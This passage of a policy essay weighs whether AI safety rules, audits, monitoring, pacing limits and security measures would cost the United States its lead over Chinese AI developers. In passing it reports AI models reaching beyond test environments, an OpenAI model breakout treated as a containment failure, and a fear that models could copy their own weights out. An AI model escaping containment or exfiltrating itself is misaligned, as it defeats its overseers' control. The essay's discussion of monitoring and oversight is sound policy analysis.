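Alexander concluded that anyone worried about the race should focus on chips first, and he criticised people who oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales to it. His main example was David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time. The criticism applies more to those people than to their argument, because someone can consistently oppose both chip exports and safety rules. Even a small loss also counts against the rules if the country could avoid it.

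### What has changed since November 2025

The cost of GPT-6 and the export ratios were forecasts. The demands on developers have also grown since Alexander made his estimate. He treated outside audits as a future request, but they now appear in the FRONTIER Act and in a voluntary pledge by six companies. The Act would also create a power to suspend work on a model, and Alexander did not estimate what that would cost.

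AI also does a growing share of the research, as OpenAI's figures on its own agents show. A rule that stops a laboratory's own staff from using a new model therefore probably slows its research more than it would have when Alexander was writing.

### What audits and monitoring cost

Published prices for audits are low. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, described four levels of audit and estimated their cost, "with very high uncertainty":

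| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system over a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months on one or more systems, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Monitors the company continuously, and at level 4 looks for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

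A year of continuous auditing at $5 million would cost 0.02% as much as a $25 billion training run. The technology arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the cost of audits at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in comments on AI accountability to NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

The cheapest audit, however, reveals the least about internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues explain that a level 1 audit covers a single system and gives little assurance about how the company handles its other models, including those it uses only in-house. Level 2 looks at the company more broadly but can still miss a training run the company does not disclose. Level 3 should catch most large hidden runs, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered it very difficult to carry out and level 4 infeasible. The higher levels also take more of the company's staff time.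 A government that wanted firm assurance about internal use could easily afford the audits but might not find anyone able to perform them.

The overhead of monitoring is harder to estimate, because monitoring uses compute every time a model runs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, collects some figures. The first version of Anthropic's filter for screening what users ask and what Claude answers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic later put the overhead at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and says this takes significant compute.

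These figures come from products, and monitoring a company's own research agents may add more or less overhead. But they show how much the overhead depends on engineering. A 1% overhead is as small as the costs in Alexander's calculation. A 23.7% overhead on all of a developer's compute would cut a tenfold advantage to about eightfold.

### Krishnan's rejoinder

The writer Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's premises but not with his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the 1–2% figure holds only if testers can work separately from everyone else, which he thought impossible in any organisation. Once researchers have to coordinate with testers, the whole laboratory tries new ideas more slowly.

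Krishnan's example was Facebook, where around 2,000 of the 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He thought the strain they put on the business was far greater than 2.5%. He added that young researchers may avoid laboratories with a lot of compliance work, and that rules tend to grow once an agency exists to enforce them, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

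The Facebook example is weaker than it looks because Krishnan did not measure the strain, and he granted that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough harm to justify it. Alexander did allow for friction by going from 0.1% to 1%. The two disagree about whether that factor of ten is enough, and neither offers data that could settle the question.

There is little evidence for the point about recruitment. A reader who knows many AI researchers replied under Krishnan's essay that most of them want the work done with some care and that many had moved to Anthropic.

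The record on whether modest rules lead to stricter ones is mixed. SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, was followed in less than a year by a federal bill with compulsory audits and a power to suspend work. But that bill has not passed, and American policy has also moved the other way. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Seventeen months later he brought back a review of new models before release, this time as a voluntary scheme. Alexander also expected modest rules now to make much harsher ones less likely, because they might prevent a disaster that would lead governments to impose them.

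Krishnan's point about speed does hold for internal deployment. When a rule requires tests before a product goes on sale, researchers can start on the next model while the testers finish. But an internal model is a tool those researchers use, and engineers may change it every day. If each important change needs approval, the reviewer becomes part of the laboratory's daily routine. How much this slows the laboratory depends on how often people have to wait and what they can do in the meantime, and an auditor's fee doesn't measure either.

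OpenAI has already accepted a slowdown of this kind voluntarily. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an employee, who writes as roon, saying that the company had taken down "a well loved system" for further testing, "at expense to internal acceleration". He did not say how much time the company lost.

Krishnan's own position is milder than his criticism suggests. He thought safety rules would be disastrous if AI begins to improve itself, the race with China is close and the rules meaningfully slow American developers. But he put little weight on AI improving itself without human involvement. He supported testing before release, protection for whistleblowers and some transparency rules, and asked people to argue about particular rules instead of regulation in general. Anyone who takes automated AI research more seriously than he does has more reason to worry about rules slowing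 American developers.

### How much a review would delay research

How much time a developer loses to a review depends on what its staff do in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, a developer brings six new models into internal use each year, and a rule holds each one for a two-week review. If all work stops during the reviews, the developer loses 12 weeks, or 23% of the year. Even one such review would delay it by more than the three to six days that Alexander's 2% comes to.

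But work would seldom stop completely, because staff could carry on with the previous model. If they get 10% less done with it than they would with the new one, the developer loses only 1.2 weeks of work during the 12 weeks of review, or 2.3% of the year.

| New models a year | During each two-week review | Work lost | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All work stops | 12 weeks | 23% |
| 6 | Staff use the previous model and get 10% less done | 1.2 weeks | 2.3% |
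| 6 | Staff use the previous model and get 50% less done | 6 weeks | 12% |
| 12 | All work stops | 24 weeks | 46% |
| 12 | Staff use the previous model and get 5% less done | 1.2 weeks | 2.3% |

The last row shows that introducing new models more often doesn't necessarily increase the productivity loss. If the developer divides the same yearly progress into twelve steps instead of six, there are twice as many reviews, but staff give up half as much in each. As long as staff can use the previous model during each review, the loss is roughly the length of one review multiplied by the year's total productivity gain.

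A two-week review sets a developer back only a little while new models make researchers slightly more productive, but it sets the developer back much further if each model greatly speeds up the research, as believers in compounding expect. The estimate also leaves out the time staff spend answering the reviewers' questions, and it assumes the reviewers finish on schedule.

### Designs that keep the cost low

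The most useful feature of a low-burden rule is that it holds back only the new model and lets staff keep working with the current one. A rule that suspended all automated research during a review would bring back the 23%.

Legislators can also shorten the wait. Evaluators with continuing access to a company, like those Anthropic has admitted, can begin their checks during training, which leaves less to do at the end. A fixed deadline would also help, if the developer could start using the model once it passed unless the reviewer had found a specified problem. Without a deadline, the delay depends on how busy the reviewers are, and Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the field's most urgent needs.

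The same paper suggests checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and automatic monitoring would cover engineers' small daily changes. This avoids most of the friction Krishnan had in mind, because nobody has to approve routine work.

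Monitoring need not make anyone wait either. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI that checks agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. The reviewers therefore learn of a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. That delay may be acceptable for badly written code, but a check after the fact would have been of little use against the OpenAI breakout of July 2026. A sensible rule could allow later checks for most work and require advance approval for a few dangerous permissions, such as access to the open internet or the ability to launch a large training run.

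None of this makes a pacing rule cheap, because slower progress is what such a rule is for.

### What companies and governments have accepted

Several leading developers have accepted some of these measures without a law. When Trump created the voluntary review of new models in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called his order an important step, according to Newsday. The review happens before release, so it does not cover models that developers keep in-house.

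The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

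- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord's first layer applies "during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It therefore covers training directly and probably covers some internal use, though "deployment" could mean only release to customers. The layer also requires companies to make sure that their models do not hack into other systems. Mascellino connects this requirement with incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

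The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for their controls in place and "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

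Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal duty, but its text leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left other questions unanswered.

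The accord is good evidence that companies can accept audits and internal controls and still compete. Six fierce competitors accepted them although no Chinese developer had signed. Trump accepted them too, though about two weeks earlier he had cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down. The accord is much weaker evidence about reviews that delay a model, because the published terms let a company start using a new model before any auditor has looked at it.

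## The reply that security and containment help the leader

A safety rule that slows a country's developers may still leave the country further ahead if it also stops a rival from copying their work. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules hurt or help America's position against China, partly because security that stops hostile AIs from hacking their way out of a data centre also stops Chinese spies from hacking into it.

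Alexander's example combines security with containment, but they affect the race differently. When security fails, the thief gains part of the leader's advantage. The argument that containment helps the leader is less direct, because a model that its developer fails to contain can do great harm without helping China.

### How a rival can copy a lead

A rival that copies a model's weights can run the model immediately, without paying to train it. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced state-backed attackers can already steal weights from American companies. The institute expects foreign governments to make this a priority once a model can do AI research by itself, because they could use the stolen copy to automate their own research. The rival would then share in any compounding research progress that the leader had hoped to keep to itself.

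A rival can also take the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better methods halved the compute a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that obtains a year's worth of new methods can do nearly three times as much with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most compute. A developer with fewer chips therefore has a lot to gain from replicating them.

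Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but methods spread through code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking into its owner's systems. Developers usually collect the model's answers through its paid API, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The dispute is about companies that violate a competitor's terms of use by doing this to its model.

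Outsiders cannot collect answers from a model that its developer uses only internally. The main dangers are therefore stolen weights and stolen methods, at least until the developer sells access to the model or a closely related one.

### Who thinks protection would help

Alexander's legal example is SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased weights. In November 2025 he called it the strictest AI cybersecurity rule on the books. He also mentioned tags that would let governments track AI chips. Safety advocates want them for monitoring a possible pause, but the tags would also make it harder to smuggle American chips into China.

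In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might have a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman if American companies slowed down and used the time to improve security. The companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might have the same abilities almost immediately afterwards.

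Estimates of the possible gain are large. The Institute for Progress reports that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes through which Chinese developers get American chips. The institute's figure comes from the American industry, and Anthropic sells one of the models that Chinese companies allegedly distil, so both estimates warrant caution.

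### The evidence on distillation and theft

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it attributed at least 28.8 million more exchanges, over about six weeks, to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank SCSP, puts the total at more than 44.8 million. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

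SCSP notes that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. The counts also measure how much the companies asked, not how much their models learned from the answers.

The American government made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly bought access through middlemen called transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. The agencies said distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper.

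Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the advisory mentions only R1 and V3. Anthropic also attributes only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to the other three. If distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy, the company must have relied mostly on other developers' models or needed surprisingly few exchanges.

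The evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also in dispute. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims and that some had praised the model's technical innovations. The agencies later said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

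China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory. A spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

All these accusations concern distillation. The Institute for Progress's warning about weights concerns what attackers can do, not a known theft. Several Chinese companies therefore probably distilled American models on a large scale, but the public evidence that China has gained from stolen weights is much weaker.

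### What strong protection costs

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to research methods.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures to protect methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
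| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No personal devices for research, formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, no staff shared between the most sensitive compartments, living quarters on site |

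*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI laboratories at security level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. The Institute for Progress wrote in 2026 that no commercial AI data centre was close to level 5.

A large developer can afford the buildings. The institute cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small trial facility at level 5 and $277–345 million for a full-sized one. The upper figure is 1.4% of the cost of the $25 billion training run in Alexander's calculation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a developer could build such a facility today with proven technology.

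RAND's design is for running finished models, not for training or research. It requires fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that changes its models every day could hardly work under these restrictions.

Slower research is probably a bigger problem than the price of the building. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 add little burden, and level 3 starts to limit how flexibly staff can work. Level 4 rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, so a laboratory would have to host its own. At level 5 nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, which is especially awkward for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some of the facilities and staff vetting would take years to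 arrange, and companies might need the government's help.

### When a slowdown pays for itself

An invented example shows how much protection security measures must provide to justify slowing research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Suppose also that security measures slow its research by 5% for a year, which sets it back 0.6 months. The measures are worthwhile for the race alone if they cut the chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points, because a tenth of six months is also 0.6 months.

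The required cut grows with the slowdown, and it doubles if a theft would cost the developer only half of its lead.

| Slowdown for one year | Progress lost | Cut needed if theft costs six months | Cut needed if theft costs three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 months | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 points | 20 points |
| 15% | 1.8 months | 30 points | 60 points |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 60 points | Cannot pay |

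A security measure can fail this test even if it causes little delay. Levels 1 and 2 would slow a company very little, but they would do little to stop a determined Chinese intelligence agency. Level 3 looks better because it addresses disgruntled employees and industrial spies, who can carry methods to a Chinese company without help from a state. Levels 4 and 5 address state attackers directly, but applying them to all of a company's research could easily slow it by more than 5%.

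A company can reduce the burden of security by applying the strictest protection only to its most dangerous models. The Institute for Progress wants the government to build a computing cluster at security level 4 or 5, where developers could move especially sensitive weights if necessary. The rest of the laboratory could then work under lighter rules, but this would not protect methods that staff discussed outside the cluster.

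Measures against distillation are easier to justify because they apply to customers and barely affect researchers. The three agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Even a tenth of the industry's seven-month estimate, or 0.7 months, would outweigh the 0.6 months in the example.

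### Whether Chinese progress depends on copying

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts that better security could help the United States, but only to the extent that Chinese innovation comes from industrial espionage or stolen weights. He writes that this "definitely does not seem to be the case".

The public record gives little reason to disagree with him about weights. Distillation is a harder case. The scale that Anthropic and the agencies describe suggests Chinese companies find it very useful, but they may not depend on it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from June, accepts that a frontier model's outputs help a new model learn to reason, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs".

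Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese developers. Independent laboratories would suffer most, while large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which reduces Chinese developers' need for access to Claude or GPT.

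Benchmark scores can't show why the gap is shrinking, as SCSP warns, and SCSP also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains. Distillation probably speeds up several Chinese companies, but the seven-month estimate seems closer to an upper limit than to a likely result.

Krishnan's objection is about the present, so it does not address the strongest argument for security, which is about future models. A model that could do AI research on its own would be worth far more to a thief than any model built so far. The strongest protections take years to put in place, so a company that waited for proof of theft would probably start too late.

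### What a thief could do with fewer chips

The usefulness of a stolen model depends on how much compute the thief has to run it. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, an American company that can run 100,000 copies of a research model might face a Chinese thief that can run 10,000. Each stolen copy would be just as capable, but the thief would complete less research, and the American company could rebuild some of its lead.

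The gap might be smaller in practice. The thief did not have to train the model, so it can devote more of its chips to running copies, while leading American companies now use most of their compute to develop new models. Ten thousand copies doing research could also greatly help a developer that had none.

Limited compute also makes distillation less effective. The Institute for Progress explains that a small model learns less from a large teacher, and Anthropic says a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil well. Controls on chip exports therefore reduce the damage from both kinds of copying. They are a good reason to use the last column of the break-even table, where a theft removes only part of the lead, though security is still necessary.

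### Why companies might need a rule

Krishnan also points out that AI companies already spend a lot on security because their weights are worth billions of dollars. If a company loses money when someone steals its model, it is fair to ask why the government should require it to protect that model.

One reason a company may spend too little on security is that it does not bear the whole loss from a theft. If a Chinese agency stole its model weights, the company might lose some sales, but the United States could lose much of its lead. The company does bear the full loss from working more slowly, mostly because it falls behind American competitors that have not slowed down. A national rule would put them all under the same restrictions. RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate protection for weights would need investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

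Outsiders also find it hard to tell how secure a company is. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that a common standard would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers, and let governments make it a condition of contracts. It recommends starting with current best practice, moving towards protection against states, and publicly funding neglected defensive technologies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

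American rules are still far from this. SB 53 requires developers to describe their security but not to meet a particular level. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* summarises draft guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. The draft describes the parts of an AI data centre and the main threats and gaps, but it does not bind companies.

Competition law may also discourage companies from acting together. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information about distillers, so that a distiller blocked by one company cannot move to another.

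### Secrecy and outside oversight

Strong security can conflict with other safety rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main way to protect methods, because no single employee can then reveal everything. But an auditor checking whether a company is hiding a dangerous project needs to see across those compartments. Under Level 4, the company also reviews what staff publish, which could make it harder for outsiders to learn about problems.

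Security and verification also conflict over equipment. The Institute for Progress recommends separate clusters for each, because devices that let outsiders check what a computer is doing can also give attackers a way in.

Companies can manage much of this by vetting auditors as strictly as their own staff and having them work on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers at level 2, so employees can still report concerns while the company keeps its secrets from foreign spies. But a foreign inspector would be much harder to admit than an American one. Securing a laboratory against the Chinese state would also make it harder for China to verify an agreement.

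### What containment contributes

The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 was mainly a failure of containment, since no outsider had to steal anything. The models still ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could shut them down and restrict access once it found out. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three similar incidents, which the Institute for Progress describes as less involved.

Some measures would help with both problems. A data centre with few outside connections is harder for a spy to enter and for a model to leave, and the institute suggests testing future models in one. It also worries that a model might soon be able to copy its own weights to rented computers. Containment would then protect the lead directly, because a rival could more easily obtain weights that had left the company.

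Other measures serve only one purpose. Checks on employees' foreign travel do not prevent a model from damaging the company's systems, and limits on a model's permissions do not prevent a researcher from taking a job in Beijing.

Containment may also help the leader by preventing the kind of disaster that Alexander expects would bring much harsher rules. He thinks safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1% to the cost of training. The Institute for Progress similarly fears that visible harm could lead to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow American research far more than a careful rule would.

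This argument depends on the reaction to an incident, which nobody can predict. The July breakout was serious, but the main federal response so far has been the voluntary White House accord. A worse incident could produce a harsher response. It could also happen in China, where a less careful developer might face its own backlash.

Reliable models also save researchers time on checking. OpenAI's October figures implied that agents could let the same staff complete at most 1.85 times as many short research tasks if nobody had to check the agents' work. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the limit falls to about 1.5 times. If good monitoring cuts checking to a tenth of the task's time, the limit is about 1.7.

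This simple example shows why a laboratory might want better containment even without a rule. The benefit is smaller if monitoring raises many false alarms or staff have to wait for permission. Because a company has a direct interest in its own productivity, this argument gives a government less reason to intervene than the argument about theft does.

### Rules that security does not justify

The security argument works best for rules that require companies to guard against insiders, investigate suspicious customers and report stolen weights. It also supports very strong protection for a few especially valuable models, but it does not support every rule on training or internal deployment. A two-week safety review, for instance, delays a model without making it harder to steal.

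Disclosure rules can even make copying easier. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote a fixed share of their compute to safety research and publish the results, including most of the code. It recognises that this could reveal useful methods, so it would allow exceptions for details such as a model's design. Each exception helps protect the lead but also reduces what outsiders can learn.

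Pacing is the hardest case. The AI Futures Project argues that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. Suppose American developers slow down by 20% for a year and lose 2.4 months of progress. If half of Chinese progress depends on copying them, Chinese developers slow down by 10% and lose 1.2 months. The American lead still shrinks by 1.2 months, so the slowdown helps in the race only if the United States uses the year to make a serious theft much less likely.

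The details of a pacing rule matter too. One of the group's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The group expects companies to release models publicly before the nine months are up. A Chinese developer with a fraudulent account could then use a new American model to speed up its own research while the company that built the model was still waiting to do the same.

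## How large the lead is and how much of it strict rules would spend

To answer the race objection, supporters of pacing have to argue that the leader has time to spare and that the benefits of delay outweigh the months lost, because they cannot claim that pacing would take little time. Whether they are right depends partly on how far ahead the United States is and how quickly a given rule would use up that lead.

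### Proposals to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project described four options in August 2026:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most advanced models, including those they use only in-house. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.
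3. **An age limit on research tools.** Companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the chance that a company's work will lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

The group would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, then use either the compute shares or the age limit while working towards the risk ceiling. It considers the risk ceiling the best option if competent people run it.

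Each option has weaknesses. Before a pause, companies could stockpile training data. Under the compute shares, a company could have a customer generate training data and then buy it back, so the group would ban such purchases. The compute shares also gain most of their extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, although the group thinks a delay is more useful later. The age limit gains more of its time later, because old models fall further behind as research speeds up. The risk ceiling relies on assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a government could use against a company it disliked.

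Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, proposed a different kind of limit. After finishing a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to improve future models' capabilities (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

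Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The waiting period delays every major new model by a similar amount, but the thresholds could stop a company for as long as its safety work lags.

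Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period on its own. It will wait 14 days, and it has delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that safety and security staff can still use a new model during the 14 days, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

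Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop altogether, finds the 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Amodei is evidently willing to give up a few months even if his competitors don't, but not a year or more.

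The rule from the Institute for Progress would take effect only once a company's automated research crossed a preset threshold. The institute thinks this could help people with different forecasts agree on a rule, since someone who expects automated research to progress slowly would expect the rule never to take effect. Even if its pace were limited, the industry might improve its models much faster than it does today.

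### How far ahead the United States is

The best-documented estimate comes from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from educational testing, treating AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.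 It then fitted trend lines to the leading models and compared the two countries.

Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some private ones, which developers cannot easily train for. DeepSeek V4 solved 90% of a well-known set of hard science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

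The gap also varies by field. In a British and American evaluation of hacking ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet Stanford University's *AI Index* put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). A small difference in scores can still take months to close, particularly on tests where the best models are already near the maximum.

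Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, which covers a longer period, shows that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Individual scores are uncertain, though. The confidence range for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, is about six points wide. The index has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range represents more than five months of progress.

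Even with perfectly accurate scores, analysts would have to choose how to convert them into a lead in months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. China is nine months behind if analysts compare its model with the January one, and three months behind if they use the July one. A straight line between the two American models reaches 110 in April, which makes the gap six months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines for this reason, and CAISI used them too.

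The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. The group did not explain how it reached either estimate, so both are best read as informed judgements. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

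Newer figures are mixed. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese open-weight models. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American model within 93 days on a new index. It did not name the American model, and Kimi was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on a separate index.

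Other reports from late November predicted that the gap would widen. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported that limits on advanced computing could push the release of Z.AI's next model into 2027.

A lead of four to eight months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for public models. For rules on internal deployment, however, the gap that matters is the one between the best models inside each country's laboratories, which public benchmarks do not measure. If an American company keeps a strong model in-house, the public gap understates the real one. This may be happening now, since Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Chinese companies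 may also have unreleased models, so nobody outside the laboratories can be sure how large the internal lead is.

### How long the lead would last

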